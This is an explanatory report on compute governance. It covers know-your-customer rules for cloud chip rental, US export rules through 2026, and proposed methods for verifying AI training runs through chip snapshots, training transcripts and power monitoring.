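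Compute controls can prevent a harm only if it comes from a model that needs a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues accepted that this is not always so. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. A similarly small model might be able to help design a biological weapon. The executive order set a lower threshold for biological models in response to this problem, but a low threshold also covers more harmless research. Sastry and colleagues concluded that compute governance suits risks from a small number of very large general-purpose models.

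Even for those models, a compute figure gives only a rough idea of what a model might be able to do, and no idea of what its developer intends. A regulator that knows a company is about to train a very large model still has to decide what to require of it. Heim told Wiblin that people used to talk about compute governance as if it could solve the whole problem of governing AI, but that he had come to see it as a tool others could use in their own proposals. Someone would suggest that above a certain threshold "we do X", and the hard question was what X should be.

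The ratings in the table are similarly limited. They give good support for the claim that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent, but they do not compare governing compute with testing finished models, making developers liable for harm or improving their security. The argument about deployment partly addresses this, because a large order for chips can alert a regulator months before there is a model to test.

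The argument that compute's importance makes it a useful means of control is therefore most convincing for visibility. A regulator that wants to know which companies may soon have the most capable general-purpose models can learn a lot from their compute, and a mistaken inquiry does limited damage. Allocation and enforcement need stronger evidence because withholding chips stops a buyer's useful work as well as any dangerous work. The authors wanted such controls only for harms too severe to repair afterwards.

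### The "compute governance era"

The phrase "compute governance era" comes from the title of Heim's interview, in which the host, Robert Wiblin, said such an era might last only five or ten years. He worried that better algorithms and cheaper chips would eventually let ordinary people train dangerous models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Wiblin asked when someone might be able to do it for $100,000.

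That would be a thousandfold fall in cost, or about ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halved the compute needed every year and that the price of computing power halved every two years. Together, these would halve the cost three times every two years, so ten halvings would take a little under seven years. Heim's rough estimate was seven to eight years, which would be 2030 or 2031.

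Heim expected it to take longer in practice. His figure for algorithms came from computer vision research and might not apply to language models. Leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, and the memory on AI chips was growing more slowly than their speed. Wiblin replied that when costs fall exponentially, even a fourfold error adds only a year or two. Heim did not commit to a date and said only that governing compute "buys us a couple of more years".

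Heim drew on an earlier paper about data efficiency to explain what might happen next. When training becomes more efficient, more people can build a model of a given ability, which he called the access effect. The leading developers can also build a better model with the compute they already have, which he called the performance effect. The compute used for leading models was also growing faster than either algorithms or chips were improving. He therefore expected the best-resourced developers to stay ahead, and hoped that governments could regulate them and use their models to defend everyone else.

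Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that would watch the internet and stop attacks too fast for any human to follow, a prospect he found terrifying. Heim thought defence might be more manual. He agreed that defenders would need the most capable systems, and that the world was not yet on track to prepare. He favoured preparations such as security standards for data centres, tests of new models on computers with no internet connection, and an emergency switch to shut a data centre down. If a developer found that its model could exploit a flaw in other people's software, he wanted the flaw fixed before the model was released.

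Wiblin objected that an attacker needs to find only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all, and that there might not be enough people to install the repairs even if an AI system found every flaw first. Addressing the same problem the following year, Sastry and colleagues proposed using the compute that governments can still control to develop defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, before dangerous capabilities spread to hardware that nobody can monitor. On this view, compute governance can influence when people gain access to a dangerous capability, and perhaps who gets it first, but cannot keep it from them permanently. Sastry and colleagues left it as an open research question whether attackers or defenders would gain more as such capabilities spread.

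## Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

The US export controls of October 2022 stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips without a licence, but they could still rent those chips by the hour. A company in Beijing can rent time on an Nvidia chip in Singapore and receive the results of its calculations without the chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, had decided in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing cloud computing capacity. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

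Chinese companies used cloud rental to access chips restricted by US export controls. The voice-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), Timothy Fist, Lennart Heim and Jordan Schneider cited reports that blacklisted organisations, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had gained access to restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental. From November 17, 2023, the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed a licence to receive the chips, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), but they could still rent them.

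Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their customers are and to report risky ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government place similar duties on compute providers.

### Why they opposed a ban

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned cloud companies from giving anyone in China or Macau remote use of controlled chips. Egan and Heim thought such a ban would be hard to enforce. They also expected American cloud companies and chipmakers to lose business because of it, while China developed its own chips or found computing power elsewhere.

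One argument for know-your-customer rules built on Heim's earlier point that a cloud provider can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall an exported chip. Export controls have to cover even small sales, because a buyer can acquire chips a few at a time and combine them into a large cluster. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer is using, so a rule for rented chips can exempt small customers and concentrate on the largest.

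However, cutting off a customer achieves little once they have trained a model and downloaded the weights. The provider has to notice a worrying training run before it finishes.

Egan and Heim therefore recommended a narrow restriction. Organisations on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign companies and institutions subject to special export restrictions, would need a licence to rent large amounts of compute. The government would first use the KYC scheme to find out what other Chinese customers were renting, and could add controls later.

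### Counting chip-hours

The scheme would cover customers whose total use passed a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached, but did not give a number of operations. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so a customer that large could afford the administrative costs. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as algorithms improved or raise it as defences against misuse improved.

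A cloud company could apply such a threshold using its billing records. Take 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's executive order, and an H100 at its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 28 million H100-hours

A customer with 10,000 chips would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, the same customer would reach it in about 23 days.

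These figures overstate the work done. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips would perform only 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 116 days and would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. A bill for chip-hours does not show utilisation, so a regulator would have to either count at peak speed or assume a typical rate. That choice would change the effective threshold by a factor of 2.5. Egan and Heim add that developers may use two to four times as much compute in total as in the final training run, because they refine a model through repeated attempts. A customer could therefore exceed the threshold while building a much smaller model than it implies.

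Egan and Heim proposed warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, which in the example would be on about days 58 and 93. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. They expected this to be rare. Orders of this size need thousands of scarce chips, cost tens of millions of dollars and usually involve the provider's sales staff, so the provider knows about them in advance. They also expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it.

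### Identity checks, records and reports

A customer above the threshold would have to supply its registration documents and the names of its directors and board members. It would also identify its beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of the company or have substantial control over it. For each of them, the provider would record a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number, and check the information against official registries. The provider would ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to rent it to others. It would keep records of the large customers it accepted or refused.

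The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and the provider would report any customer that matched one. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs included a place on a sanctions list, a board with close ties to a country of concern, and funding from an unclear source. Others related to how the customer used the service, such as large data transfers to or from a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than current leading models need. This last sign would flag an ambitious but honest developer as easily as a dangerous one, which fits Egan and Heim's wish to warn the government of sudden advances in AI, whoever makes them.

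For the same reason, Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to cover American customers as well as foreign ones. A rule for cloud companies alone would not cover developers that train on their own chips, as Google and Meta do. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for such companies to monitor their own use and keep equivalent records, but said this would probably need new legal authority.

Egan and Heim argued that the scheme would protect privacy because a provider could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's code or data. That holds for the threshold, but less so for the warning signs. A provider would need more than billing records to track where a customer's data goes. It would also struggle to check a customer's stated purpose, since both training and inference can occupy thousands of chips. Some cloud services use "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible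 for the provider to see what the customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the type of cluster and the way its chips are networked, which customers specify when they order. They did not want to go much further, and cited the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as evidence of how strongly the technology industry resists government demands that affect privacy.

Cost is a common complaint about KYC in banking. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much smaller burden for cloud companies because the rules would involve only a few large providers and a few of their customers. But they expected that number to grow each year under a fixed threshold, because training compute was doubling every six to twelve months.

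### How a customer could hide a large run

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers have split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid the reports. This is called structuring and is a crime under US law. A cloud customer could try to split its computing in the same way. If three providers each supplied a third of the 28 million H100-hours, each would bill for about 9.3 million, too few to trigger the 50% warning. Three accounts at one provider, opened in the names of different companies, would have the same effect.

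Egan and Heim pointed out that slow links between sites make it unattractive to train a model on three clusters at once, but a developer could use the clusters one after another. It could train with the first provider for 39 days, save its progress and continue with the second. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bytes per parameter, the saved files would take up about 6.5 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could move in an hour and a half.

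Egan and Heim would rely on a provider's own fraud checks to catch customers with multiple accounts at that company. Such checks probably exist already to stop people from getting around the terms of service. Providers would have to share information to catch a customer who divides their computing among several companies. Competitors that exchange customer data may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on what was allowed. They saw an encouraging precedent in a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

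Another suggestion was private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. Cloud providers could then add up the computing hours of any customer they shared. The method depends on good identity checks, because it finds no match if a customer uses a different shell company with each provider.

Egan and Heim hoped that a Treasury rule due to start in January 2024 would make shell companies less useful by requiring firms to disclose who ultimately owned them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that rule. Egan and Heim also suggested that government investigators carry out spot checks, which is practical as long as few customers rent this much compute.

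### A regulator and foreign partners

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to design the scheme with industry, keep it up to date and enforce it. They cited banking to show why enforcement was needed. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim proposed substantial fines, possible rewards for whistleblowers and a power to order providers to suspend a customer.

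The new unit would know less about the technology than the companies it supervised. Microsoft had publicly called for KYC rules, which made cooperation easier, but Egan and Heim warned that the government would need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Like Anderljung in 2021, Egan and Heim feared that customers, especially those who cared most about privacy, would leave for countries with weaker rules, and that American cloud companies could lose their lead as a result. They proposed persuading other countries to adopt matching schemes, beginning with Japan and European countries, which together had about a quarter of the world's data centres. Later, an international body could set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 in 1989, does for money laundering. The United States could threaten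 to withhold chips from countries and companies that refused, though Egan and Heim thought diplomacy should come first. Agreement was far from certain, since Japan saw no need for further AI regulation at the time and Britain was wary of burdening its industry.

### From the 2021 order to the stalled rule of 2024

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The order was aimed at hackers who rented American servers for attacks, and did not mention large AI models. Egan and Heim proposed building on it, with light checks for all accounts and a full investigation of those above the compute threshold.

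President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Until the department chose its own definition, the order defined such a model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster that fast would contain about 100,000 H100s, so a model trained on 10,000 of them for a year would not have met the definition.

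The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on January 29, 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify all foreign customers, however little they used, and report foreign training runs of the kind Biden's order described. The proposal was stricter than Egan and Heim's on small foreign accounts, but it did not cover American customers. The department had not completed the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the AI reports. Trump's 2021 order remained, but the account checks it called for were still not in force four years later.

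Attention then shifted from identifying customers to restricting Chinese ones. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not yet approved the bill in November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

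Also in January 2026, BIS made KYC a condition of licences for some chip exports to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS finally addressed the cloud gap directly with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

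The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It does not treat renting out a chip as an export. The companies covered are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China. The requirement also applies if a data centre received its chips for another purpose and later starts serving such companies. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

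"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and about 750 H100s would reach the threshold. Even at peak speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

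Egan and Heim's threshold counted operations over time, whereas this one limits how much hardware a data centre can make available. An operator can check that when it signs a contract, without keeping a running total. A limit on capacity also works better against a customer that moves from one provider to the next, because the customer never has more than about 750 chips at a time. Renting from several providers at once is harder to stop. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if their operators run them as a single network, but seems to count unconnected ones separately. Slow connections between these clusters would make them poor for training one large model, though still useful for inference or many smaller projects.

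To apply the rule, suppliers and data centres need to know who their customers are. The rule requires "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. Tang gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting chips to China.

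Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in those countries. Stan also notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

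The rule partly addresses the concern that customers will leave for foreign providers, because it applies according to the chips a provider uses, whatever the provider's nationality. A Chinese company that leaves an American provider's overseas data centre for a Malaysian one will face the same restriction if both use Nvidia hardware. The company can still switch to a provider with Chinese chips, as Egan and Heim feared it would under a ban.

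The restriction is much broader than the one they recommended. It covers every company based in the listed countries, not only those on the Entity List, and starts far below the scale of a frontier training run. How close it comes to a ban will depend on how many licences BIS grants. It also gives the government no information about what American developers are training, which was half the purpose of the original scheme.

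The rule may leave part of the cloud gap open within the United States. It applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in Virginia, for example. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to bring some foreign use of American data centres under export controls, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology.

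## Verifying training runs

A government can use know-your-customer rules to find out who is renting thousands of AI chips, but not whether the customer is using them to train a forbidden model. Rival states have the same problem with each other, and neither is likely to limit its own training runs if the other can break the rules in secret.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023), then at Harvard University, set out how inspectors might verify training runs. He wanted a scheme that governments could use to oversee their own companies and countries could use to check each other, even against skilled state hackers. Inspectors would establish how much compute a training run used, what kind of data went into it and how the finished model scored on agreed tests. A government could then, for example, require approval for runs above a certain size, or ban training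 on code for cyberattacks. Shavit argued that if China and the United States could agree on permitted uses of advanced chips and verify them, it might be possible to avoid or reverse some export controls.

### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, interrupts training at random times, copies these weights to the owner's storage and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that changes if the data changes and cannot be used to reconstruct the data. The chip either stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it or signs it and sends it to the inspectors. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict the next snapshot could briefly swap in the weights of a harmless model.

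The developer keeps a training transcript of the settings and code, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). For each snapshot, the developer gives the inspectors hashes of the matching transcript. The transcript goes only to a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The cluster tests the transcript and reports whether it passed, so the inspectors never see the data or the weights.

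Governments also keep a register of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. Inspectors pick chips from the register at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They do this in the data centre or at a neutral site to which the owner sends the chips.

Without the register, an owner could train on chips that inspectors didn't know about. Without snapshots, a developer could hand over the genuine transcript of a permitted run and conceal a forbidden one. A snapshot without a transcript doesn't show how long the training lasted or what data went into it. Physical inspections are necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its security and switch off the logging. Shavit expected most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find.

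### How many chips to inspect

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors need only a sample large enough to include one. Shavit's formula for the size of the sample is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each inspection period, and Tₘ is the length of that period in days.
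- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP, and T is its length in days.
- a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.

The term H ÷ (a × T) gives the number of chips in the run, and dividing it by C gives their share of the owner's stock. The term with the exponential is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the period.

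Take a run the size of PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022 with 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that an owner of 100,000 H100s finishes such a run in 30 days, that inspectors come every 30 days, and that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average:

chips in the run: 2.56 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 30) ≈ 990

chance of success per inspection: (990 ÷ 100,000) × (1 − e⁻³) ≈ 0.0094

inspections for a 90% chance of success: ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0094) ≈ 244

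If the chips run at full speed, the inspectors would have to examine about 244 a month, or nearly 3,000 a year. At 40% utilisation, the run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, and about 97 inspections a month would be enough.

If a rule forbids only training runs above a certain size, a snapshot from early in a run does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped below the limit. Shavit's formula therefore counts only the compute used beyond the limit, and his scheme guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. To be sure of catching a run the size of PaLM, inspectors would have to set the limit at half that size, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

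Larger runs are much easier to detect. For the same owner, Shavit calculated that detecting a run the size of GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, would require about 24,300 inspections a year, but one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require only 60. Shavit also found that using fewer chips for longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. With a tenth of the chips, each inspection is a tenth as likely to succeed, but the run lasts ten times as long, so inspectors make ten times as many visits. Using more chips for a shorter time increases the chance of detection.

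He also estimated the staff that a worldwide system would need. He assumed that there would be 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end would then require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021. The estimate does not include the people and chips needed to check transcripts. For a run the size of Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives only about 4,600 inspections a year for the same number of chips, which would take five inspectors.

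### Catching a false transcript

A dishonest developer could invent a harmless history for an incriminating snapshot. Most crudely, it could claim that the snapshot shows the random numbers from which training starts, so no training had yet taken place. Inspectors could repeat the whole run to check, but this would take as much computation as the original, and small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers would make the two runs diverge.

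Shavit built on Proof-of-Learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs. The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the training between them, using the declared data. A segment passes if the resulting weights are close enough to the declared checkpoint, allowing for rounding differences.

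Other researchers soon found ways to fool Proof-of-Learning, which Jia's group had designed to stop thieves who had a copy of the model but did not know how its owner had trained it. Shavit's task is harder because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows its true history and might be willing to use as much compute on the forgery as on the run itself.

Shavit suggested several ways to make forgery harder. Developers would have to generate their starting weights from a short, known number, so that nobody could present one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. They would also log a hash of their data and settings before training, so a forger would have to choose the false data without knowing what a later snapshot would contain. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem and did not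 claim these measures were sufficient.

Four months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the broader idea of a "proof of training data", any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a model. One of its tests uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen in training. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data that supposedly came just before it, the developer's training transcript is suspect. The paper also had developers commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which a training program derives its random choices. Together, its tests caught every attack then known from the Proof-of-Learning literature.

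The memory test is better at exposing false data than at finding omissions. Liu and Sharma (2026) pointed out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show the expected traces of all its declared data and still have trained on something else as well. Their system records every training step. After each step, it reduces the weights to a much smaller set of numbers and hashes them, along with the data used. It adds these hashes to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. The system also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the declared training program produces the recorded result.

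Liu and Sharma tested their system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It increased the largest model's training time by at most 19% and its memory use by at most 11%. That is a big advance on a method that existed only on paper in 2023, although Llama 3.1 405B has 200 times as many parameters as their largest model. The working version relies on a scrambled program on the developer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge or modify. They built the system to make published research more trustworthy, but a state's hackers would be much tougher opponents than a researcher exaggerating a result. Like any transcript, their record covers only the runs that a developer declares.

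Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else, could in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster. Shavit dismissed them in 2023 as too slow for large training runs, and they still are. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, one forty-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, describes proofs of training as much harder than proofs of inference and still at the prototype stage.

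### What nuclear inspections suggest

Shavit took nuclear inspections as his model. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined how well such inspections had worked under agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system for each type of agreement had no known major failure.

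Checks at declared sites under Shavit's scheme would not reveal a secret data centre full of unregistered chips. Nuclear inspections once had a similar weakness. IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones they visited. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The negotiators of the original rules had apparently expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, and thought that governments would not let inspectors search more widely. After Iraq, dozens of states agreed to give the IAEA more power to look for undeclared sites.

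Baker was more optimistic about secrecy and cost. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design. Baker's rough estimate was that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules covered only very large training runs. Baker treated the cost of adding security features to chips separately, and thought that making it acceptable would take research.

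Baker recommended starting with a limited verification system that governments could expand later. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, then expanded to all declared nuclear facilities, and began to look seriously for secret ones only in the 1990s. He also wanted researchers to develop secure ways of inspecting chips before a crisis created demand for them. He acknowledged that the comparison is weak in one respect, because governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections out of fear of nuclear war and gave AI security a lower priority.

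*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a different objection, that no measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. This objection is weaker against rules about the size of training runs, which inspectors can check by counting chips and measuring electricity. It is much stronger against rules about what a model may be able to do, because even with a perfect transcript, inspectors would still depend on tests that may miss some of the model's abilities.

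### Older chips and tampering

By 2023 chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's snapshots require. He hoped these chips would matter less as faster ones replaced them. For newer chips, O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to report what a chip has computed. The simplest is compute accounting, in which a meter on the chip counts the chip's activity, for example in clock cycles, and the chip signs the total. A regulator could add up the totals for a training run and compare them with a compute threshold. A program inside a secure enclave could check something more specific, such as whether the training data included material on weapons, and report only the answer.

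Some of the technology for verifying training runs exists. Nvidia's H100 can encrypt data passing between the chip and its host computer, although a run on thousands of chips would probably also need encryption on the fast links between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot project in which the UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, used secure hardware to test a model confidentially. A limited open-source program also produces signed certificates showing which code and data went into a model.

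Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attack by a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Chipmakers can correct some flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the hardware itself would require replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between China and the United States, each side might also suspect that the other's chipmakers had built in a way to cheat.

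Baker and colleagues propose separate monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips. Network taps would record samples of the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. If the chips consumed twice as much electricity as the declared work should have taken, the owner would have to account for the rest. This is a more promising way to deal with older chips than waiting for them to wear out. But it would require a lot of equipment, possibly one device for every chip, and the best network taps would need changes to the hardware that links the chips. Until researchers have made substantial progress, they expect that a determined owner could get around both the external devices and the chips' own features.

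Monitoring devices can also be tampered with or used for spying, so each side needs a reason to trust them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for the cables between a data centre and the outside world that does not need a processor both sides trust. The gateway would hash everything that enters or leaves. An optical splitter would send the owner a copy of whatever went to the inspectors, so the owner could confirm that it contained only hashes. The gateway would also alter the timing and technical labels of outgoing messages, where a developer might hide stolen or undeclared results.

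Inspectors could later ask the owner to produce the data behind randomly chosen hashes and prove that declared work had generated it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such requests would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The gateway would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design still requires physical surveillance of the building, since an employee could otherwise carry the model out on a hard drive.

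### Telling training from other work

AI chips can also model the climate or run a finished chatbot. In 2023 Shavit knew of no easy way to distinguish these tasks from training, so he proposed letting owners exempt some chips from the snapshots. Exempt chips would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden run. Researchers have since made the most measurable progress on this problem.

Chips report their own power use and temperature, and Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari showed in 2026 that these readings usually reveal training. But the owner controls the software that collects them and could replay old readings while the chip did something else. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models in training and in use, and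 25 other workloads. From five seconds of data, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference. The program detected three of their four methods at least 99% of the time, even when it had not encountered that method before. The hardest to detect was training only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The program detected this in 48 to 88% of cases, and in at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief drop in power during a weight update. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

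A monitor trained on known ways of disguising a training run may miss new ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which the monitor instead learned what an H200's current looked like during permitted work and flagged anything that differed. Although it had no examples of training, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

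The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. The method also depends on an honest recording at the start. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm's threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether and gave no sign that anything was wrong. All these results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters.

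A single power meter for the whole data centre would be far easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to follow this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. When the developer made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

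Of eight ways to hide a training run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. The most effective version of this escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. If frontier models also needed that much more, few developers would find it worthwhile. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and batteries or other equipment in a real data centre might smooth out the rhythm in power use. The meter would also react to any other work with a similar cycle.

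### Colluding owners and small runs

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, perhaps on their government's orders. If ten companies, each with 100,000 H100s, split the PaLM-sized run from the earlier example, each would supply about 99 chips, and 244 inspections at one company would have only a 20% chance of success. Inspecting all ten at the same rate would restore the chance to 90% but require ten times as many inspections. Shavit proposed that an international body treat the world's chips as if they had a single owner, though he thought this practical only for the largest runs.

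Researchers have not solved this problem, and technical progress may be making it worse. O'Gara and colleagues warn that newer training methods depend less on fast links, so a run could be spread across clusters in different countries. They also describe how a few hacked chips could pass training results between clusters that inspectors believed were separate. An international register of chips would help inspectors see the whole stock, but none exists.

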